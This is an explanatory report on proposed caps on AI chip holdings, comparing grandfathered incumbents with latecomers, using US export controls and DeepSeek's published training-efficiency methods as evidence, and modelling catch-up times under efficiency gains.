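# Algorithmic efficiency and latecomers under caps on AI chips

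## Chip caps, existing stocks and algorithmic efficiency

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic that AI models run on, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. A chip cap, or holdings cap, is a legal limit on the number or total computing power of AI chips that a state or company may hold. Advocates want to slow or halt the development of AI systems that they consider too dangerous to build yet. They target chips because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and because few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to make them.

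No treaty caps chip holdings today. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, drafted a complete agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, offers recommendations for an example scenario. Many drafts would restrict something other than holdings. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would limit the size of training runs. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap chip production. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is probably the nearest any government has come to capping holdings. It sorted countries into three tiers and capped the chips that the middle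 tier could import (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs*). Four months later, the US government announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Why a treaty might leave existing stocks alone

Suppose a treaty caps each company at 10,000 chips, and one company already owns 100,000. The treaty could require that company to scrap 90,000 chips, or let it keep them all and apply the cap only to others. The second option is called grandfathering. It lets holders keep the chips they had before the cap took effect, even if they exceed it. An incumbent is a company or state with a large stock of chips when the cap begins, and a latecomer is one with a small stock.

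The case for grandfathering is mostly practical. A cap would achieve little unless the states with most of the chips signed it, and those states would lose most from a low uniform limit. The hardware that trains new models also runs existing ones for paying customers, so a treaty that shut down those services would quickly meet opposition. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, inspectors would locate existing chips, gather them in monitored facilities and let current uses of AI continue. According to the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, the weak security features in today's chips make gathering them in declared sites the only feasible option short of physically destroying the chips.

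The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a loose precedent. It recognised five states that had already tested nuclear weapons and bound the other members not to acquire any. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes that treaty as a model for AI, but its version would restrict how members use their chips, not how many they own.

Grandfathering existing chips would write an unequal distribution into law. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research organisation Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it attributes 1.12 million, or about one in eighteen, to China. The count is imprecise, since hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner. But a treaty that froze holdings at anything like these figures would leave Chinese developers far behind in hardware for as long as it lasted.

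### From chips to training compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the A100, an older chip from the US company Nvidia. At its rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, one A100 executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

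The general formula is

C = N × r × t

where C is training compute, N the number of chips, r the useful FLOP per second that each chip delivers and t the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100, the chip that treaty drafters often use as a yardstick, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real runs get less, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A fair working figure is 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, roughly 40% of the peak. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so one H100-class chip does about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. A stock of 10,000 chips does about 3 × 10^25, and a stock of 100,000 about 3 × 10^26.

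Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The 10,000-chip stock would reach that threshold in 29 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that set off a stock market sell-off in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which the same stock could supply in less than two weeks.

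The formula also shows that a holdings cap limits how fast a developer can compute but not how much it can compute in total. The latecomer with 10,000 chips can reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP too, if it lets one run go on for 900 days. Hardly anyone would do that, since chips fail and the training method would be out of date long before the end. A cap on holdings therefore works by delaying developers with fewer chips. Catch-up time, meaning how long a latecomer needs to reach a capability that the incumbent has now, is the natural measure of the advantage the incumbent gets from its larger stock.

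In practice, no developer puts its whole stock of chips into one training run, because it also needs chips for experiments and customers. Chips also differ in speed. If the treaty limited only the number of chips, a holder could replace its Hopper chips (the generation of the H100) with Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell chips and gain computing power without breaking the limit. A drafter would therefore do better to count in H100-equivalents, the unit that Scher and colleagues use.

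### Efficiency and effective compute

A cap acts on N. It does nothing directly about how well a developer uses the operations that its chips perform. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, through better methods or better data. The usual way to put it into a formula is

E = C × A

where E is effective compute and A is an efficiency factor relative to some older method. If a new method reaches the same result with a quarter of the FLOP, A is 4.

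If the latecomer with 10,000 chips adopts that method, its 90-day run still uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but its effective compute rises to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 40% of what the incumbent gets from 100,000 chips with the old method, up from 10%. The time the latecomer needs to match that run falls from 900 days to 225. If the incumbent adopts the method too, its own 90-day run rises to an effective 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and the ratio returns to ten to one. The latecomer is then much closer to what the incumbent could do before adopting the method, but no closer to what it can do now. Much of the disagreement about latecomers is over which of these comparisons matters.

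The factor A is harder to estimate than the formula suggests. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw training compute, but they recommend that regulators use raw compute as a first filter because effective compute is much harder to measure. Some gains also come after the main training run. They cite estimates that later improvements, such as further training on selected examples, can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually costs around 1% as much as the original run. These figures date from 2024. Using a single value for A also assumes that a method helps small and large runs by the same factor, which may not be true.

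A technique that halves the computation behind each answer in inference (running a trained model) does not change A, because training a new model takes as much computation as before. Under a cap, though, training and inference draw on the same stock of chips. A latecomer might use 6,000 of its 10,000 chips to serve customers and 4,000 to train. If it halves the computation needed to serve them, it can train with 7,000 chips, raising its C by 75% without buying any more. The real gain would probably be smaller, since customers tend to ask for more when answers get cheaper.

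Cheaper inference can also improve a model's answers. Rhodium Group notes that OpenAI's o1, the first prominent "reasoning" model, performed better when it used more computation on a question, so a developer that cuts the cost of each step can afford more steps. DeepSeek's methods lowered the cost of both training and inference, and in early 2025 the company charged about 4% of OpenAI's price for access to a comparable model. That price also reflects inference costs and commercial strategy, so it is weak evidence of what the company spent on training the model.

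### US export controls as a stand-in

No cap on AI chips exists to study, so the nearest evidence comes from US export controls on AI chips for China. In October 2022 the US barred sales of the H100 and similar chips. Nvidia sold China a modified version, the H800, until a second round of controls barred that too in October 2023. In December 2024 the US extended the controls to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Policy loosened in 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to license the weaker H20, a decision that Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes as a sharp break with the earlier approach. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products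 to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers rented computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The same rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule.

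The main difference between export controls and a cap is that export controls restrict Chinese buyers while American companies can buy as many chips as they can pay for. Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, and its shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. A cap with grandfathering would freeze both sides. Since 2022, American developers have been able to raise both C and A in the formula, whereas an incumbent under a cap could raise only A. Chinese developers have therefore been chasing a faster target than a latecomer under a cap would face, so their record may understate what efficiency could do for such a latecomer.

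There is also an error in the other direction, because export controls govern sales, while a cap would govern possession. A Chinese company can add computing power within American law, or beyond its reach, by buying chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei or finding smuggled ones, and until November 2026 it had more room to rent chips abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the controls depend on checking how buyers use chips after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries and blocking access through the cloud, but provide no means of doing any of these. Licensed sales have also been large. If Nvidia's Chinese customers paid about $31,000 per chip, roughly the price of an H100 in 2025, then $2.4 billion bought them about 75,000 chips in a single quarter, not far short of the incumbent's whole stock in the example above. A cap that counted every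 chip would have prevented this. So when a Chinese model comes close to an American one, the developer may have had better methods, or just more chips than outsiders assumed.

Analysts already disagree about how algorithmic efficiency affects existing export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms and cheaper inference have made a policy built on hardware outdated. Rhodium Group, writing just after DeepSeek's breakthrough, called algorithmic progress a complement to computing power and expected the leading developers to use the new methods to build bigger models. For a chip cap, the dispute raises two separate questions. The first is whether efficiency erodes the advantage of a grandfathered stock, so that a latecomer with 10,000 chips ends up close to an incumbent with 100,000. The second is whether efficiency makes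 a cap on holdings pointless, because a legal stock becomes large enough to train the systems that the treaty was supposed to prevent. The second could happen without the first, since the incumbent could keep its entire lead while latecomers, some way behind, also become able to train those systems.

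## How DeepSeek trained its models on restricted chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese company in Hangzhou, released the language model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. It trained both on H800s, chips that Nvidia modified for China. Its engineers have described their methods in enough detail to separate two kinds of saving. Some methods get more useful work out of each chip, which raises r in the formula for training compute, and others get the same result from less computation, which raises the efficiency factor A. The difference matters under a cap because r can never exceed the chip's rated speed, while A has no known ceiling.

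### The chips and the V3 run

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. The main run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days. Two shorter stages, one to extend the length of text V3 can handle and one to tune the model to answer users, brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours.

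The H800 was a better chip than the label "export version" suggests. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, report that Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also slowed 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for language models. It seems to have left the lower-precision arithmetic used in training at full speed. In one measurement each H800 did 432 trillion FLOP per second, which the engineers give as 43.7% of the peak. That implies a peak of about 988 trillion, nearly the same as the H100's. A treaty that counted chips in H100-equivalents would therefore count each H800 as roughly one.

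### Mixture of experts

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, whereas an ordinary "dense" model uses all of them. Each of V3's 61 layers except the first three contains 256 small networks, the "experts", plus one shared expert that processes every token. When a token reaches one of these layers, a router scores the 256 experts and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score, and doesn't run the other 248 experts for that token. According to Zhao and colleagues, training V3 takes 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from the US company Meta.

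Routers tend to favour a few experts, and the chips that hold those experts become a bottleneck while others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that counts only when the router chooses where to send a token. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, replacing the penalty with the bias raised the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 40.2 to 46.3, but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.3 to 67.2.

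None of this saves memory. Any token may need any expert, so all 671 billion parameters have to fit in the chips' combined memory. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, and training has to store other data as well. A developer with very few chips could run short of memory well before it ran short of computing power.

### Multi-head latent attention

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. For each earlier token it stores a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds what the token contributes. This avoids recomputing them, but the key-value cache grows with every token. V3 has 128 parallel attention heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers each, so an uncompressed cache would need 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

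Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version instead. A trained matrix shrinks the data for each token to 512 numbers, from which the model can rebuild the keys and values. Another 64 numbers encode the token's position, so the cache holds 576 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, 61 layers take up about 70 kilobytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B uses 516 kilobytes, even though it also saves space by sharing keys and values among heads. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the cache would take up about 7 gigabytes, compared with about 52 for Llama.

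Most of this saving comes in inference, since a chip with memory to spare can serve more users at once. The saving does little for A in the main training run, but a developer under a cap can move chips from serving customers to training, as the first section explained.

### 8-bit arithmetic

According to Zhao and colleagues, no openly released large model before V3 had used 8-bit numbers in training. DeepSeek used them for most of the multiplications in V3's training. An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit one, and a Hopper chip can in theory multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast. The number of operations stays the same, so the method raises r without changing A.

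Eight bits can represent at most 256 different values. Software has to scale a table of numbers so that the largest one fits, and if that number is a thousand times larger than the others, the others round to almost zero. DeepSeek reduced this error by using a separate scaling factor for each group of 128 intermediate results and each 128-by-128 block of parameters.

The H800 also loses accuracy when it adds up a long series of 8-bit products, because it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the running total into a 32-bit register after every 128 products. The engineers also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and the router, at higher precision. In trial runs on models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the training loss, a measure of prediction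 error, stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

### Working around the slow links

The H800's slow links were a serious handicap for training V3. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to travel between chips at almost every layer. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing.

The main countermeasure was a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds batches of data into the chain of chips from both ends so that a chip can compute on one batch while it sends or receives data for another. DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. Usable speeds were about 160 gigabytes per second inside a server but only 40 between servers, so the router sends each token to experts in at most four of the eight servers. The token crosses the slow network once for each server, and the faster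 internal links then carry it to the right chips. DeepSeek halved the traffic to the experts by sending tokens in 8-bit form. On each H800, 20 of the 132 processing units handled communication and so were unavailable for training arithmetic.

Despite the H800's slow links, DeepSeek's engineers got roughly the speed one would expect from an unrestricted H100. At 250 billion FLOP per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 3.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, almost exactly the working figure of 4 × 10^14 for an H100-class chip. They did not get much more, even with 8-bit arithmetic. The H800's full 8-bit speed, which no real run comes near, is only about five times the speed they reached, so the large savings must have come from A.

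### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six FLOP per active parameter per token. Two of them are the multiplication and addition that produce the model's output, and about four go into working out how to adjust the parameter. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives

V3: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

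Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Training Llama took between 11 and 12 times as much compute as DeepSeek's model. Nearly all of the difference comes from Llama's larger number of active parameters, since Meta used only about 5% more tokens. With the per-token compute figures from Zhao and colleagues, which include attention, the ratio is a little over 10.

DeepSeek tested both models in its own evaluation software, before any tuning for users. V3 scored 87.1 to Llama's 84.4 on MMLU, 61.6 to 49.0 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, and 65.2 to 54.9 on HumanEval. Llama was slightly better at predicting ordinary text and clearly better on RACE-High, a reading test, where it scored 56.8 to V3's 51.3. If these results are accurate, by the end of 2024 a developer could match or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most tests with about a tenth of its training compute, which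 puts A at around 10 for this pair of models.

Mixture of experts was already several years old when Meta chose a dense design, so part of the factor reflects Meta's choice rather than anything DeepSeek invented. The uneven scores also suggest that data played a part, because DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code in its training text. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the size of their best models, so outsiders could not work out the same ratio for them, and both companies may already have been using similar methods. Comparing V3 with an older model also cannot show whether a latecomer would gain on an incumbent that adopts the same methods.

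### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek calculated the best-known figure about V3, a training cost of $5.576 million, by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

DeepSeek's published experiments give a lower bound on the compute it used for experiments on V3. It compared 8-bit with 16-bit training, the router bias with the usual penalty, and predicting two tokens ahead with predicting one. The larger versions of these tests used models with about 21 billion active parameters and between 0.54 and about 1 trillion tokens per run. If each comparison took two full runs, then at six FLOP per active parameter per token, they used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP together, or a sixth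 of V3's main run. Failed ideas and unpublished tests would add to this total.

The 5,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek lists for V3's post-training also look too low. DeepSeek trained V3 at this stage partly on answers from an internal version of R1. The published R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, so the 5,000 can hardly include those used to train the internal version.

The figure also doesn't show what the hardware cost. At the H100's price of about $31,000, 2,048 chips would cost about $63 million. The network would add about $9 million, based on Zhao and colleagues' estimate of about $4,400 per chip for this type. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, outside estimates for the V3 project run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. News reports often compare DeepSeek's figures with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,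 that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million, as CTV News notes. Altman's number may cover far more than a single training run.

Chip-hours are the more useful measure for assessing a cap on chip holdings. A latecomer with 10,000 H800s could repeat the whole V3 training run in under 12 days if it already knew exactly what to do.

### Reinforcement learning and the cost of R1

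R1 starts from V3's base model, the version before any tuning for users. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek improved its reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the well-scored ones more likely. The method, group relative policy optimization, works in groups. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and a program checks them, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. Leaving aside a further reward for correct formatting, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each answer then gets an advantage:

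advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how far the model may change in one step. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, correctness gives no training signal.

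An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, usually of similar size, to predict the rewards. DeepSeek's method uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computation the second model would need. This saving is the main advantage, since in DeepSeek's own test the older method came close to the same mathematics scores after careful tuning.

DeepSeek first applied this directly to the V3 base model and called the result R1-Zero. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model. It trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, trained on about 800,000 selected samples,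 and then applied reinforcement learning again.

Generating millions of long answers during training is inference, so V3's efficient inference helped here. Besides latent attention, V3 has an extra module that predicts the token after next. The main model then checks the prediction, and this process makes generation about 1.8 times as fast.

The first version of the R1 paper, from January 2025, didn't give a training cost. CTV News reported that the revised version, published in *Nature* that September, did. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips. Preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That is about 5% of the chip-hours used for V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes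 that the $294,000 is in addition to the roughly $6 million for the base model. The total also excludes preparatory experiments on a model with 30 billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning of this sort works only if the base model already gets the answer right some of the time. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this ability to the large amount of mathematics and code in V3's training data, and reports that some web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. In early 2025, then, a developer could add reasoning cheaply only if it already had a strong base model.

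### An older stock of chips

Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 to China for only about a year, until October 2023. According to The Decoder, Nvidia has confirmed that it delivered DeepSeek's H800s before the restrictions took effect. It was referring to the 512 chips used in the R1 run, but the 2,048 used for V3 were the same type and probably came from the same purchases. Nvidia had an interest in saying that its sales were lawful, and US officials had earlier suspected DeepSeek of holding H100s without authorisation. DeepSeek also used A100s for its preparatory experiments on R1. Selling A100s to China became illegal in October 2022, so DeepSeek most likely bought them before then.

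When V3 came out, the chips used to train it were more than a year old, and DeepSeek could not legally buy more. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but they installed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints."

The controls in effect grandfathered DeepSeek's existing chips, stopping new sales but letting it keep what it had. V3 and R1 are evidence of what skilled engineers can do with a modest stock of good chips acquired before the rules tightened. They are much weaker evidence of what a latecomer could do if it started a cap with almost none. DeepSeek may not even have been a small holder, because 2,048 is the number of chips in one training run. Its total stock may have been much larger, even without counting the banned Blackwell chips it was later reported to have obtained.

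### V4 and cheaper attention

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 in two versions, the large Pro and the small Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives their sizes, and the rule of six gives rough estimates of the compute used in their main training runs.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
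| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

V4's main novelty is in its attention. In standard attention, each new token attends to every earlier one, so the total computation grows with the square of the text's length. V4 alternates between two kinds of layer that need less computation. In the first, the model merges the cache entries of each short run of tokens into one, and a small, fast scoring component selects the merged entries that matter most for the current token. In the second, the model merges far more tokens into each entry and attends to all the entries. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 layers in V4-Flash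 select 512 entries each, and 20 layers use a cache compressed 128 to 1. At a length of one million tokens, each of those 20 layers reads about 7,800 compressed entries instead of a million.

DeepSeek compares V4 with V3.2, an updated V3 whose attention already took less computation. At one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache, while V4-Flash needs 10% of the computation and 7% of the cache. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running models, calculate that V4 needs a cache of 9.6 gibibytes (about 10 gigabytes) at that length, against an estimated 84 gibibytes for a model like V3.2. The savings are much smaller for short texts, where attention takes up little of the computation. But AI agents and reasoning models produce very long texts, both in use and during reinforcement learning.

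V4 also continues the work on slow links. It uses a finer schedule that splits the experts into small groups, so computing can start as soon as the first group's data arrives. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives. DeepSeek tested the schedule on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. Its engineers calculate that V4-Pro needs one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion FLOP per second of computing, and that links faster than this add little. Restricting the links between chips, as the first export controls did, therefore only weakly constrains developers who can redesign their models.

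DeepSeek updated most of V4's parameters during training with a procedure called Muon instead of the standard one, because Muon reaches a good result in fewer steps. In DeepSeek's internal tests, the base version of V4-Flash beat that of V3.2 on most benchmarks, although V4-Flash's main training run took about a quarter less compute than the original V3's. DeepSeek also used its better methods to train V4-Pro, which took about three times as much compute as V3. That is just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the rule of six, and probably over it if attention and post-training are included. By DeepSeek's own estimate, V4-Pro still trailed the best closed models in reasoning by about three to six months.

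## The view that efficiency lets latecomers catch up

By the end of 2024, DeepSeek could match Llama 3.1 405B on most tests with about a tenth of the training compute. A saving of that size would let a latecomer with 10,000 chips match anything an incumbent with 100,000 chips could have trained without it. People who expect latecomers to catch up think such savings will continue. They argue that a large stock of chips gives only a temporary lead, because the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling and each further increase in compute adds less than the one before.

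### A fixed budget against a growing one

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) turned this intuition into a mathematical model. They compare two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. One keeps spending $1,000 on each new model, and its models are the "meek" ones of the title. The other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Each year, cheaper hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as many FLOP per dollar, and better methods multiply their effective compute by a further 2.8. Effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the other.

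To turn compute into performance, they use a scaling law, a formula that earlier researchers fitted to the results of many training runs:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the loss, or prediction error, and C is effective compute. The 1.7 is a floor, the part of human text that no model could predict. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, because 10^(−0.155) is about 0.70. Going from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.26, but going from 10^25 to 10^26 lowers it by only 0.04. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the limited number of abilities needed to predict human text. Small models learn the common ones, and larger models add narrower, rarer ones.

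Subtracting one developer's loss from the other's gives the gap after t years:

gap = 1070 × (10^20)^(−0.155) × [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

Both terms in the square brackets start at 1 and shrink towards zero, so the gap rises from zero, peaks and then falls back towards zero. With these numbers it peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year the larger developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much on each model. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after roughly a decade.

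Few people care about loss itself, so the researchers also converted it into scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The gap in scores also grows and then shrinks. The larger developer keeps its advantage for longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

The paper's real-world evidence is limited. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens with the best models at any price, and found that the cheaper models had closed much of the gap on a harder version of MMLU. But prices also depend on competition and profit margins. When they sorted models by number of parameters, a rough proxy for training compute, the results were inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or even growing.

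They expect people who only want to run models to catch up even faster. If the cost of inference falls ninefold a year, the slowest estimate they considered, a user with a fixed budget can soon afford to run the largest models available. This helps a latecomer only if somebody publishes those models. If incumbents keep their best models private, the latecomer has to train its own.

### Catch-up time when stocks are frozen

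In the meek-models paper, the richer developer can always buy more computing power. A cap with grandfathering takes that option away, which makes the case for catching up stronger. Let R be the ratio of the incumbent's stock to the latecomer's, and let g be the factor by which efficiency multiplies effective compute each year. If the latecomer starts with effective compute C, it has C × g^t after t years. The incumbent started with R × C. The latecomer reaches that level when g^t = R, so

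catch-up time = ln R / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Published estimates of g span roughly the range in this table.

| Yearly efficiency factor g | Catch-up time, 100,000 chips against 10,000 | Catch-up time, 1,000,000 chips against 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 13 months |

The lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two stocks, so a stock 100 times as large as the latecomer's gives only twice the lead of a stock ten times as large. If the treaty let holders swap old chips for faster ones, the latecomer with 10,000 chips would need about 20 months at Gundlach and colleagues' rates of improvement in methods and hardware.

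Without a cap, the latecomer falls further behind every year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same MIT group, estimates that the largest training runs grow about 4.1-fold a year. If the incumbent grows at that rate, a latecomer with a fixed stock and a g of 3 falls another 1.3 years behind each year, since ln 4.1 / ln 3 is about 1.3. The latecomer starts 2.1 years behind. Three years later, it would need almost six years to match the incumbent's newest model, compared with 2.1 years under a cap.

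Under a cap, the loss gap also starts shrinking on the first day, with no initial rise. For 90-day runs on 10,000 and 100,000 chips, the scaling law gives a gap of 0.036, which falls by about 16% a year at a g of 3. These runs are far larger than the ones behind the formula, so the exact figures are not very reliable. A gap of 0.036 is also less negligible than it looks, since by Gundlach and colleagues' own calculation, an ideal observer would need only about 73 tokens of text to tell, with 95% confidence, which of the two models predicts it better.

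All this assumes that g stays the same under a cap, but it might fall, because researchers need chips to test new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress. A lower g would lengthen every catch-up time in the table.

### A constant lag is not a closing gap

The formula measures catching up with the incumbent's *starting* level. If the incumbent adopts the same methods, it is still ten times ahead in effective compute when the latecomer reaches that level. Whether this lead matters depends on how capability rises with compute.

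Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so that every tenfold increase adds the same amount, k. Then

gap = k × log10(R × C × g^t) − k × log10(C × g^t) = k × log10 R

If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, the efficiency factor cancels out of the gap between the incumbent and the latecomer. An incumbent with ten times the chips stays exactly k ahead however fast methods improve, where k is the capability gained from a tenfold increase in compute. This assumption is realistic. Fogelson and colleagues cite research that derived a common capability scale from many benchmarks and found that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute.

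Their paper is largely a correction to the earlier one, and three of its five authors worked on both. They call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually vanishes and "mighty" if the gap persists. They prove that any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%, is meek. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

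That strict condition applies when the ratio between the two developers' compute keeps growing. If a cap freezes the ratio, latecomers can catch up as long as each further doubling of effective compute adds less than the last and the gains eventually shrink toward zero. So latecomers would catch up on more measures under a cap than in an open race, though still not on a measure that rises by the same amount with each doubling.

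On some measures the gap would even widen. The research organisation METR estimates an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues treat this as a power law in compute. If the incumbent's models have a time horizon of four hours and the latecomer's two hours, an eightfold increase in both takes them to 32 and 16 hours. The ratio stays the same, but the difference grows from two hours to 16.

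A latecomer can catch up with an incumbent on older tasks while remaining just as far behind on tasks that have only now become feasible. Fogelson and colleagues assume that errors fall roughly in proportion to the loss above the floor. Under that assumption, a latecomer with a tenth of the incumbent's compute makes about 1.43 times as many errors at every date. If the incumbent's model fails on 1% of steps, the latecomer's fails on 1.43%. If one failure ruins the whole task, they complete 37% and 24% of 100-step tasks. Once both make a tenth as many errors, they complete 90% and 87% of those tasks, and hardly anyone would pay much for the difference. But tasks of 1,000 steps have now become feasible, and the models complete 37% and 24% of them.

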